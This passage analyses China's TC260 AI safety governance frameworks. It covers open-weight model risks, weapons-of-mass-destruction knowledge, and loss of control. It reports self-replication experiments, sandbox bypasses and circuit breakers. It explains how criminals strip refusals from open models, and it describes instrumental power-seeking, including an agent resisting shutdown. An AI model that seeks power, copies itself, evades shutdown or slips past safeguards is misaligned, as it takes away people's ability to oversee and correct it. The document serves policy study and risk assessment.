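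The accounts of version 2.0 describe no specific remedy for falling demand for labour. Sheehan and Singer see the pairing of risks with technical countermeasures as the core of the document, and they report such measures for weapons knowledge, open-source models and loss of control. Geopolitechs lists explainability, adversarial training (training a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them), watermarks and kill switches as technical measures. The governance measures it lists include ethical reviews, evaluation systems and shared risk databases. These are examples, so the document may well contain a measure that addresses labour demand more directly.

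A cybersecurity committee is unlikely to have a good answer to job losses, though. The usual responses are retraining and unemployment insurance, which other parts of the state run. Changing a model would address job losses only by making the model less useful.

The remedy is also politically awkward. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 appeared while the Communist Party was promoting its AI+ Plan, which aims to use AI to upgrade the economy, society and government, and that China hopes AI will help with its ageing population and persistent deflationary pressure. An ageing country may benefit from having machines do some of its work, but people who lose their wages spend less, which would make deflation worse. The entry is more candid than most of the others because it names a risk that government policy could itself cause.

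### Electricity, land and water

Version 1.0 included the risk that attackers might use up an AI system's computing resources. The new entry concerns AI's own consumption of resources that others need. According to Jiang, the drafters warn that "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" is accelerating the consumption of electricity, land and water, which they see as a challenge to the balance between supply and demand and to green, low-carbon development. Geopolitechs also mentions carbon emissions.

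The word "disorderly" suggests that the drafters object to poor planning rather than to the amount of power AI uses. Neighbouring cities might, for example, each build a data centre when one would be enough. On that reading, China could keep expanding its computing capacity as long as someone coordinated the work. The entry therefore fits the government's enthusiasm for AI better than the entry on labour does.

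This also affects who could reduce the risk. A developer can make a model that uses less electricity per answer, but total use may not fall. Cheaper answers encourage people to ask more questions, and the drafters observe that small models have made AI much easier to deploy. Planners and local governments decide how many data centres to build and where. As with labour, none of the measures Geopolitechs lists deals with the problem directly.

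Version 2.0 lists water use beside employment, among the effects on society. This grouping makes sense if the drafters care mainly about shortages, since a city that runs short of power has a social problem whatever the effect on the climate. Other classifications also include environmental effects. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, for example, makes environmental impact one of its ten main categories, on the same level as privacy and security.

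### Open-source models

Version 2.0 refers to "open-source" models, but the risks it describes come from models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Chinese companies had already released many of these models when version 2.0 appeared. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative discussion of open models' risks by the Chinese government, which had generally supported such models.

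Version 1.0 already listed the risk that flaws in foundation models pass to the products built on them. Version 2.0 extended this to open-source models, which other developers often fine-tune (train a little further for a particular purpose), and added that the defects may grow worse as they spread.

Flaws are harder to repair in a model with open weights. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. When users have downloaded copies, each user has to learn of the flaw and replace the model, and many never will. But outsiders can examine an open model closely and may find the flaw sooner.

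The other risk is deliberate misuse. Version 2.0 warns that open-source foundation models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious ...". A criminal who wanted a language model to write convincing phishing emails once needed the money and skill to build one, or had to trick a commercial service into helping. With an open model, the criminal can train away its tendency to refuse and train it on examples of successful fraud. Version 1.0 had no entry for this risk, although its entries on cyberattacks and crime covered what such a model might do.

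For both risks, Sheehan and Singer report a single technical countermeasure, strengthening "the assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". They find it "unsatisfying" but think the drafters' acknowledgement of the risks is itself significant.

Their criticism is fair, and the measure is weaker for malicious models than for inherited defects. A hospital might at least learn from an assessment that its base model has a flaw. A criminal's model is dangerous because of what the criminal did to it, and the base model may have no flaw to pass on. Assessors could also measure how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, which would be useful to know before release, but the quoted wording doesn't include this.

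The countermeasure for open-source models also doesn't specify how hard to test, who should do the testing, or what result should prevent a release. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* uses leaks of personal data to show how much more an auditor needs. The auditor has to choose a test, define what to measure and decide in advance which results are serious. In the published test it uses, researchers placed email addresses in the text given to GPT-4 and checked whether the model would reveal them. It never did when they simply asked. After they showed it one example of a model giving such data away, it revealed the addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. An auditor told only to assess leaks could have stopped after the first result and missed the others.

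That last question matters most because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. For risks whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with limits set in advance, and keeping the ability to roll a system back or shut it down. A developer of an open-weight model can do the testing but cannot roll back or shut down downloaded copies. Version 1.0's remedies for misuse include tracing how customers use a system, which also depends on a company running the service. One measure in version 2.0, removing sensitive weapons data from the training material, would still work after an open release because a criminal could not easily restore the missing knowledge.

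Version 2.0 includes slightly more than the technical countermeasure. Geopolitechs lists "open-source and supply chain security" among version 2.0's governance measures but does not explain what the state or industry should do. Weak rules in this area are also common outside China. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source development, which it counts as a single indicator.

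The drafters may have been brief because a rule that made companies withhold dangerous models would restrict a practice in which Chinese developers were doing well and which the government had supported. Asking for better assessment places little burden on those companies and leaves room for a stricter standard later if assessors find something alarming.

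## Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons

Both versions of the framework include the risk that AI will help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. Version 1.0 covers it briefly and treats it as misuse. Version 2.0 explains how a model might acquire the dangerous knowledge.

### The two wordings

In 3.2.2(c) of version 1.0, TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the abilities non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It lists this risk with cyber weapons under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and attributes it to "improper use or abuse".

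Version 2.0 calls the risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". According to the passage Jiang quotes, models often learn from broad datasets that may include basic knowledge of such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up outside documents before answering. Version 2.0 warns that extremists or terrorists could use these capabilities to learn how to make the weapons, and even to make and use them, which would undermine existing control regimes and threaten peace in every region. Version 1.0 instead mentions national, economic and public health security.

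"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) here means that people lose control of knowledge, not that an AI system escapes from its operators. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. In general use, it can mean that a thing stops working as people intend, or that people lose the ability to manage it. The weapons entry fits the second sense, because a model that answers a terrorist's question may be working exactly as its developer designed it.

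Version 2.0's wording shifts some of the attention from the person who misuses a model to the model itself. A developer could argue under version 1.0 that a model is an ordinary tool until somebody abuses it. In version 2.0, the risk begins earlier, when the developer chooses the training data. This is more practical because developers can inspect a dataset but cannot know what their customers intend.

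Both versions describe the people who might misuse AI, version 1.0 by their lack of skill and version 2.0 by their aims. The newer description covers a trained chemist in a terrorist group, whom version 1.0 left out, but no longer covers a reckless amateur with no political cause. Both versions seem to place the risk among the application risks, although knowledge stored in a model would fit at least as well among the inherent risks.

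Sheehan and Singer call the new entry "perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government" that training inevitably gives models dual-use knowledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites them as describing a specific official recognition of this. But "inevitably" is stronger than the passage Jiang quotes, where the drafters write only that datasets "may include" such knowledge. One of the drafters' remedies is to keep the knowledge out of the training data, which would make little sense if they thought this impossible.

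Hong Yanqing, the Beijing professor who commented on version 2.0, also gives it slightly too much credit. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, he says version 2.0 brought existential risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, into policy considerations. TC260 had already listed that use in version 1.0, a year earlier. Version 2.0 added an explanation of how the knowledge to develop such weapons reaches a terrorist.

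### Dual-use items, missiles and radiological weapons

The phrase "dual-use items" comes from export control. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies it to goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses, especially those that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. A precision machine tool, for example, can shape parts for a car or a missile.

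Missiles can carry weapons of mass destruction, so export rules usually control both. In 2002 China issued separate export rules for missile, biological and chemical items, in addition to its existing rules for nuclear ones. TC260 lists the same four kinds, and the drafters probably borrowed the list from export control. They may have included missiles more by convention than because they had a particular danger from AI in mind. In the passage Jiang quotes about what terrorists might do, the drafters mention nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but not missiles.

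Export control is an imperfect model for AI because customs officers can stop physical goods, but instructions for making them can be emailed across a border. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, discusses this difficulty in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of essays by Chinese scholars on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. He writes that states have kept nuclear weapons from such groups largely by controlling key materials and technology. He doubts that limits on quantities or materials could work for AI models, data and computing power, because they are spread widely through the civilian economy.

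Under measure 4.1.2(f) in version 1.0, anyone who provides AI models or algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements. The closing table cites this measure for poisoned training data, but it would fit the misuse of dual-use items much better.

Neither version mentions radiological weapons in the wording that TC260 or its translators give. These weapons, such as "dirty bombs", spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Sheehan and Singer describe the entry as covering "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, but the text they quote has no word for radiological. A Chinese regulator could still read "nuclear" broadly enough to include a dirty bomb, or treat one as terrorism under the entry on crime.

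A laboratory that based its tests on TC260's list might leave out radiological weapons, and one that used a foreign CBRN test might leave out missiles. A November 2025 World Internet Conference report covered both by referring to "CBRN and missile" domains, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The report proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive parts of these fields.

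### The border with ordinary crime

In version 1.0, the entry just before the weapons risk, 3.2.2(b), covers the use of AI in "traditional" crime. TC260's examples are terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs.

The kind of weapon separates the two entries, not the identity of the user, since terrorism is among these examples. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to hide money from the police, the case belongs under 3.2.2(b), and if the same person asks about nerve agents, it belongs under 3.2.2(c). An ordinary bomb would presumably count as traditional crime even if it killed many people, because conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons.

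In version 1.0, putting a risk under the wrong one of these two entries would have little practical effect, because TC260 cites the same technical and governance measures for both. Treating them alike is hard to justify. A provider might reasonably tolerate a few wrong answers about gambling to keep a service useful, but tolerating a few about biological weapons could be disastrous.

### The countermeasures

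In the closing table of version 1.0, TC260 pairs the weapons entry with end-use tracing (4.2.2(b)) and limits on a service's functions (4.2.2(a)).

That row of the table omits a more obvious measure, 4.1.2(c), under which developers should exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. TC260 placed it among the data measures and cited it only for improper training data and data leakage, so an engineer who looked up the weapons risk would not find it. Sheehan and Singer report that in version 2.0, excluding this data is one of the countermeasures for the weapons risk. The change fits the drafters' new interest in what models contain.

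The three measures hold up very differently when a system can look up documents, or when a developer releases a model with open weights:

| Measure | If the system can look up documents | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude sensitive training data | Weak, because the system can find what the model never learned | Partly effective, because every copy has the same gap, though users can train the model further |
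| Limit functions | Useful, because the operator can restrict sources and refuse requests | Weak, because users can remove the limits |
| Trace end use | Useful if the operator keeps records of searches and answers | Weak, because the developer can't see what users do |

Excluding data from training does not stop a system from retrieving it, and the framework identifies retrieval as a route to weapons knowledge. An operator would also have to control which documents the system can search. Once someone has downloaded a model and connected it to their own documents, nobody else can control what it searches.

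A deeper problem is that version 1.0 doesn't define "sensitive". Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, argues in the CISS collection that the danger comes from a model's ability to combine scattered information and put it in context, not from contact with sensitive raw data. If she is right, a developer could remove every document about weapons and still leave much of the danger, because the model would learn the underlying science from ordinary textbooks. Removing the textbooks as well would make the model useless for medicine or industrial chemistry. Excluding the most specific material still seems worthwhile because it leaves an attacker with more work to do, but other defences are needed too.

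Limits on functions work best for products with a narrow purpose. A bank's customer service assistant can refuse to discuss viruses and still do its job. But a general assistant serves many purposes, and an assistant for chemists has to discuss toxic substances. Providers of these assistants must judge individual users and requests, which is much harder than removing a feature.

Tracing end use is another idea from export control, where a seller asks who the buyer is and what the goods are for. An AI provider can similarly look for suspicious patterns and close an account, but by then the user may already have the answer. The provider also can't tell from its records what the user does in a laboratory afterwards.

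Some CISS authors suggest ways to recover a little oversight of open-weight models. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, proposes that cloud companies check the background of customers who rent computing power to train large models. These checks might catch a group that needs a lot of computing power, but not someone who runs a small model at home.

Xiao's own proposal looks more promising. She would base the decision to release a model on what it can do. Developers could openly release general reasoning or programming tools, but they would restrict models that showed CBRN-related capabilities. Before releasing any weights, they would test how non-specialists might misuse the model and bring in outside experts, for example in biosecurity. Such tests would reveal dangerous abilities even if the developer had carefully filtered the training data. They would be less useful if a model became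 dangerous only after someone modified it, unless the testers also tried such modifications.

### Chinese evidence on whether the risk is real

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks advanced models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning AI escaping human direction. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* justifies the platform on the grounds that developers' own assessments are not standardised or independently verified, and that occasional outside tests don't show changes over time.

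The platform's main measure is a Risk Index. Over one year, the highest biological score that any model had reached rose by 38%, and the highest chemical score rose by 17%. These increases suggest that the problem is growing, but they don't measure the typical model, because the highest score so far can never fall and a single risky model is enough to raise it. A 38% higher index also doesn't mean that an attack is 38% more likely, or that any model has crossed the point where it would give a terrorist substantial help. The platform's four areas include neither nuclear weapons nor missiles, so it covers only half of TC260's list.

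The Chinese government has expressed concern about chemicals in particular. A white paper on arms control, published by the State Council Information Office on 27 November 2025, describes the risks from the convergence of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the newsletter's assessment, this is the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight these risks explicitly. The white paper gives the subject a higher political standing than a technical document from TC260 could.

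The white paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons don't mention risks from AI. Test results don't easily explain this choice, because chemical risk had the smallest increase of the four areas on Concordia AI's platform. The newsletter suggests that the government may have wanted to draw attention to its leadership on AI and chemical safety, having recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese government bodies have referred to biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere. The passage on chemical weapons is therefore good evidence of official interest, though it is a poor guide to the size of the danger.

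Other influential Chinese institutions gave the subject less attention. Three days before the white paper, CAICT, the state-backed academy, published a 58-page report on AI safety that didn't discuss CBRN risks. The newsletter described this as surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. CAICT did test open-source programming models for their usefulness in cyberattacks, which are easier to study safely than CBRN risks.

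The CISS collection, published in March 2026, has the fullest discussion of terrorists and criminals, but its evidence on weapons comes mainly from abroad. Xiao cites tests by OpenAI and outside experts in which GPT-4, without safeguards, helped non-specialists understand complex chemistry faster than ordinary searching did. The model could help with planning but could not carry out or check a real synthesis. She also cites a December 2025 RAND report, which found that three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could give fairly accurate technical guidance relevant to making a dangerous virus.

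Both studies concern American models that are now old. They make it plausible that newer models could help more, but they don't show how a Chinese model would respond. They also measure the quality of a model's explanations, and someone with a good explanation may still fail in the laboratory. Xiao notes that the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, another of her main sources, mostly analyses possible threats and doesn't document cases of non-state actors carrying them out. She describes CBRN misuse as fairly unlikely but extremely severe in its consequences, and says there is broad international agreement on this.

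Sun's essay on terrorism similarly describes terrorist groups' use of language models as scattered and experimental, and its clearest examples involve propaganda, recruitment and radicalisation. It gives no evidence that any group has made a weapon of mass destruction with AI's help. This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but the technology is improving quickly, so the low number of attempts so far is a weak guide to future risk.

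Another contributor, Qi Haotian of Peking University, questions the focus on models' abilities. He argues that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when combined with weak laboratory supervision, materials that people can obtain across borders, and practical know-how that spreads online. On this view, inspecting laboratories and checking orders for materials could prevent an attack even if someone had already obtained the knowledge from a model. TC260's three technical measures all apply to AI systems and their data, so they leave these checks to the authorities that regulate laboratories and suppliers.

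## Loss of control, self-replication and self-awareness

The frameworks use "loss of control" for three different problems. In section 3.2.2(a) of version 1.0, TC260 lists it with outages and falling performance as a problem that can affect a power grid or a self-driving car after improper use or an outside attack. In version 2.0, the phrase also describes weapons knowledge reaching extremists. The third problem, in the last entry of version 1.0 (3.2.4(c)), is an AI system trying to take control away from humans. Version 2.0 covers this danger in a longer entry.

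A car is out of control in the everyday sense when its steering software crashes. The car has no aims, and the danger ends when it stops. Engineers have far less experience with a loss of control in which an AI system copies itself to a rented server so that nobody can switch it off.

An agent may ignore a stop command because of a programming error or because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task, and the operator sees the same behaviour either way. Chinese regulators have started to write rules that don't depend on knowing the cause. A May 2026 policy on AI agents, described in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

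### The parts of the entry

TC260's entry on uncontrollable AI in version 1.0 is a single sentence listing five things, of more than one kind, that AI might do as the technology develops.

| Part of the entry | What kind of thing it is | Whether anyone can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring external resources, such as money or computing power | An ability | Yes, in a closed environment |
| Self-replication | An ability | Yes, by checking whether a working copy is running |
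| Self-awareness | A state of the system | Partly: testers can check what a model knows about itself, but not whether it has experiences |
| Seeking external power | A motive | Partly, by watching what a model does when nobody has asked it to gain power |
| Attempting to seize control from humans | A motive, which needs several abilities to succeed | Only in simulations, or through the other parts |

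Developers can limit a model's abilities by denying it access to the internet or to its own files. But a motive comes from training or from the task, so to deal with it they have to change the training or the task.

A model's ability can be dangerous even if the model has no motive to use it, because a person can tell it to. For example, a criminal could order a model to spread copies of itself, much as people release computer viruses. TC260's wording doesn't clearly cover this case, since it describes AI that acts "autonomously".

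An AI system could seek power to achieve an ordinary goal, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. For example, if a company tells an agent to keep a website online whatever happens, the agent could seek more servers, administrator rights and a way to stop anyone from shutting the agent down, because each would help it keep the site running. Safety researchers call this kind of power-seeking instrumental.

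### Whether self-awareness is needed

Two of the five parts, self-replication and acquiring resources, clearly don't require self-awareness. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, and ordinary cloud software rents extra servers when traffic rises.

For the other parts, the answer depends on what "self-awareness" means. It may mean consciousness, so that there is something it is like to be the system, or only that the system has accurate information about itself, such as where its files are and who can switch it off. This information would greatly help a system avoid being shut down, but consciousness might make no difference.

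TC260 doesn't define "self-awareness" in version 1.0. CISS quotes the Chinese heading of the version 2.0 entry, which refers to the "awakening" of self-awareness and puts the word for self-awareness in quotation marks. Perhaps the drafters didn't mean the word literally, though they use it without quotation marks in the entry itself.

The English translation in the CISS glossary makes self-awareness look more important than the Chinese does. The Chinese entry is one long list: AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The English ends a sentence after self-awareness and starts the next with "This could drive AI to seek external power". "This" could refer to the whole leap, but many readers will take it to mean self-awareness. Jiang's translation in China Daily keeps the original list.

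The difference could affect how a laboratory tests its models. The Chinese text does not support the idea that self-awareness is the source of power-seeking. A developer who believed it was might worry less about power-seeking in models that seemed unaware of themselves, and the website example shows why that would be a mistake.

Evidence of self-awareness is also hard to interpret. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT discussed self-awareness in its November 2025 safety report and cited a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. But programs can exchange coded signals without being self-aware, either because a developer designed them to or because the code is faster than speech. A more practical concern is that people can't supervise agents if they don't understand what the agents are saying to each other.

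### Two ways to define loss of control

In the CISS glossary, Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, applies the two general senses of "loss of control" to AI: a system doesn't operate as humans intended, or humans can't effectively supervise it and intervene. He used the version 2.0 entry on self-awareness as a reference, but his definition is much broader.

The first half of the definition is probably too broad. A chatbot that invents a court case is not operating as its makers intended, yet few people would say its makers had lost control of it. The second half is more useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the system's goals. It would apply even to a system that had behaved perfectly so far, if nobody could stop it.

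Li also borrows two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group, and suggests replacing the armed group with an AI system. The "effective control" test requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. The "overall control" test requires proof that the state supported the group and organised, coordinated or planned its military actions.

The analogy works quite well for agents. A person who approves every payment an agent makes has effective control, while a person who sets its budget and reviews its work each week has something closer to overall control. Effective control becomes impractical once an agent takes thousands of steps a day. Li doesn't recommend either test, so the glossary doesn't specify how much control humans need to keep.

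Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts cases by their consequences instead. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It then compared them by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). The result is three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
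- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

An AI failure in a power grid would be a deviation or a bounded loss of control, depending on how much damage it caused. TC260's entry on uncontrollable AI does not distinguish degrees of severity, so it covers both an attempt to seize control that people stop within an hour and one that succeeds permanently.

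TC260's wording is better than Apollo's for one scenario, in which an AI system permanently takes power and leaves humans alive but unable to decide anything important. This scenario doesn't fit Apollo's strict category, which requires extinction, or its bounded category, which requires that people can still contain the harm. TC260's entry covers it because the entry concerns control and doesn't mention deaths.

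Apollo also describes a path to disaster that TC260's entry omits. It warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has enough abilities, resources and permissions that a single trigger could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The system might gain its access by exploiting weaknesses, as in TC260's entry. But people might also grant that access themselves to save time or money, and the trigger might be an ordinary malfunction, so control could be lost without the AI seeking power.

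Version 1.0 deals with this second path only in guideline 6.3(h), the advice that users in key sectors should keep AI under human control.

### The single countermeasure in version 1.0

Uncontrollable AI is the last of the three ethical risks in version 1.0, and its only technical countermeasure is 4.2.4(b), the emergency controls for key sectors.

This measure is aimed at the wrong place. A system that could replicate itself and acquire resources would probably show these abilities first in the laboratory that built it or on a rented cloud server, neither of which is necessarily in a key sector. Emergency controls in a power station would limit the damage if the system reached it, but they wouldn't help anyone notice the problem earlier.

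TC260 includes better measures elsewhere in the same document. In guideline 6.1(d), it asks developers to find reliable "alignment algorithms", ways to make a model's behaviour match human values. In governance measure 5.6, it calls for research on explainability, partly to prevent harm from unintended decisions by AI systems. The closing table cites 5.6 only for risks from models and algorithms.

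The drafters may have had no better technical measure to offer, since nobody in 2024 had a proven way to stop a highly capable system from seeking power. The short entry and its modest countermeasure at least don't overstate what could be done. It's harder to explain why the drafters didn't ask developers to test for self-replication, since such testing was already possible.

### What version 2.0 added

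Version 2.0 changes the framework's treatment of uncontrollable AI by rewriting the entry, adding a governing principle and an appendix on trustworthy AI, and proposing new countermeasures.

The new entry begins with the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence that exceeds expectations. Such a leap would be harder to prepare for, because a developer who tests a model every six months could miss one that happens between tests. The entry also suggests that the dangerous abilities will arrive together and in the future, which is questionable for self-replication.

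TC260's preface to version 3.0 describes the danger differently, referring to models that learn and improve themselves in a self-reinforcing process. It treats this acceleration as an emerging trend and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control the technology's speed and direction. The five parts of the version 1.0 entry did not include self-improvement, although it could explain how a leap might happen.

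The new principle is called "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". As CISS quotes it, it calls for strictly preventing uncontrolled risks that threaten human survival and development, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. None of the four principles in version 1.0 mentioned human survival.

The first of the appendix's basic principles for trustworthy AI is human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, it calls for a system of human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. This mostly covers ordinary supervision. It would stop a bank from letting software refuse a mortgage without any human review, but it barely addresses an AI system that deceives the person who is supposed to decide.

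Version 3.0 keeps both the principle and the appendix. China Daily reported that a separate Chinese guideline from May 2026 similarly calls for human control and emergency intervention at key stages of AI applications.

The countermeasures are more concrete. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The CISS glossary adds that developers should regularly test whether a model could pose a risk of loss of control. Regular testing improves on version 1.0 because it gives developers something to do before an emergency.

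### How far a circuit breaker helps

A household circuit breaker cuts the power when the current gets too high. An AI circuit breaker would automatically stop a system that did something forbidden, such as connecting to an unknown server. With one-click control, a person would decide whether to stop the system and could do so with a single command.

An automatic breaker reacts only to signs its designers thought of, and a false alarm could shut down a system that a hospital depends on. A person can use judgement but may notice the problem too late, especially when an agent works much faster than anyone can read its records.

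Self-replication is the bigger difficulty because a switch stops only the copy that the operator controls, not copies running elsewhere. The switch therefore has to work before the system copies itself, by responding to early signs such as an unexplained attempt to read the model's own files. Open-weight models have no central switch.

Someone must also have the authority to use the switch. A company may hesitate if a shutdown would lose it money. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, according to AI Safety in China. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. A World Internet Conference report from November 2025 proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments.

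These proposals would help most before a system escapes. They would also cover laboratory experiments, which the emergency controls in version 1.0 could easily miss. But neither is part of the framework, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

### Whether the classification plays the risk down

Version 1.0 arguably played the risk down. TC260 put a possible contest between humans and machines in the same group as changing attitudes to fertility. An engineer who sees the word "ethical" may leave the matter to a review committee. The heading also places the risk "in the future", which makes it sound less urgent.

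However, TC260 didn't rank the risks it listed, so the last one isn't necessarily the least important. The label is also defensible, because whether humans should keep authority over machines is an ethical question, even if keeping it is a technical task. If TC260 had wanted to ignore the subject, it could have left it out, as it did with several other risks that it added a year later.

Version 2.0 gives loss of control more prominence by including a principle on it. The principle applies to the whole document and appears well before the list of risks, where loss of control is one of nearly thirty entries. That entry has moved to the derivative risks, which is still an odd place for it, but its position matters less now that the subject has its own principle.

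In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun, the researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls the revision a "major leap" in the logic of governance, Jiang reports. In his reading, the core objective has changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The framework's purpose is to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

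The CAC published this reading, which suggests that the regulator was at least comfortable with it. But Wang overstates the change. Most of the listed risks, such as biased data, leaks and fraud, still have little to do with control in his sense. In version 1.0, TC260 had already asked users in key sectors to keep AI under human control, and the drafters of version 2.0 extended that idea to everyone.

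According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. As with weapons, he credits version 2.0 with introducing a risk that version 1.0 had already listed. His reading of the new principle as a requirement to guard against runaway risks to human survival is better supported.

Both commentators support the framework, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how regulators will act. Sheehan and Singer offer a more political reason to think the concern is sincere. An AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, and the party has shown for decades that it dislikes losing control in other areas.

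The principle and appendix give these risks more importance than the old ethical label did, but they do less to change what a developer must do. The principle forbids an outcome without describing how to prevent it, and the accounts of version 2.0 don't report any test result that would require a developer to stop.

### The low priority from CAICT

CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, ranked the risk lower. In its November 2025 report, published two months after version 2.0, it gave self-awareness and loss of control from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most tasks) a "medium-low priority". CAICT plays a central role in China's AI standards and safety tests and belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is separate from the CAC.

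CAICT based its ranking on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are less severe but already happen, and CAICT gave them medium priority.

The ranking doesn't directly contradict version 2.0. Version 2.0 describes loss of control as a possibility that nobody can rule out. CAICT agrees that it would be terrible but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon, and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. An organisation with a limited budget could reasonably spend more of it on current problems.

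The method is less convincing for irreversible disasters. If data leaks turn out to be more common than expected, regulators can raise their priority next year, but they may not be able to correct a similar mistake after an AI system has taken control. Low technological maturity is also a poor reason for delay if version 2.0 is right that abilities could appear in a sudden leap.

The ranking may reflect a broader difference in emphasis. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests pay more attention to whether models comply with domestic laws and values. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, who said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". According to CNA, Chinese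 policymakers treat AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern through standards, regulation and oversight.

Beijing takes the risk seriously but doesn't support a slowdown. When American AI executives called for a more moderate pace in September 2026, a China Daily editorial dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. CNA reported on the editorial on 14 September, the day TC260 released version 3.0.

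### What tests of self-replication have found

Of the risks in this entry, self-replication has the clearest experimental evidence, and some of the best-known tests come from China. In December 2024, three months after version 1.0 appeared, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves without human help. The models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each had about 70 billion parameters.

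The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to replicate itself and left it to work out the steps. They counted a trial as a success only if a separate copy was running at the end. In ten trials each, the Llama model succeeded five times and the Qwen model nine. The same group later tested 32 AI systems and reported in 2025 that 11 could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

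The researchers asked the models to copy themselves, so these results show that the models can do it but are little evidence that they would do it unasked. The setting also made copying easier, because the models didn't have to steal their own files from a well-guarded company or pay for a server, and nobody was trying to stop them. In the real world, a copy would pose little threat if it ran out of money or an administrator deleted it the next day.

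Version 2.0 presents self-replication as something that might follow a future leap in intelligence, but two ordinary models had already replicated themselves in the laboratory tests nine months earlier. If version 2.0 had separated self-replication from the rest of the entry, it could have said that the ability already existed in a basic form, while self-awareness and a contest for control remained speculative.

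The UK AI Security Institute has tested the harder steps separately with RepliBench, published in April 2025, which covers the abilities a model would need to spread across the internet, including obtaining computing power and keeping its copies running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 for the most difficult versions. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025, it reported success rates of about 60% for two leading models.

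Those scores come from simplified tests, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. So the scores are better evidence of a rising trend than of what the strongest systems can do now.

By September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, had called for particular vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes (closed testing environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside, Outlook India reported. A model can do all of this without copying itself or becoming self-aware. TC260's original entry does not mention this kind of break-out, although a break-out may be the first sign of lost control that an operator sees.

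## Information, cognitive, ethical and social-order risks

Many of the harms on TC260's list, such as a fake news story or a lender rejecting one ethnic group, can occur while people remain fully in control of the AI. In version 1.0, TC260 sorts these harms into three groups. Information-content risks concern what AI produces, for example whether it is false or illegal. Cognitive risks concern what people come to believe and pay attention to, even if everything they see is true. Ethical risks concern how people treat one another and whether familiar ways of living and working survive.

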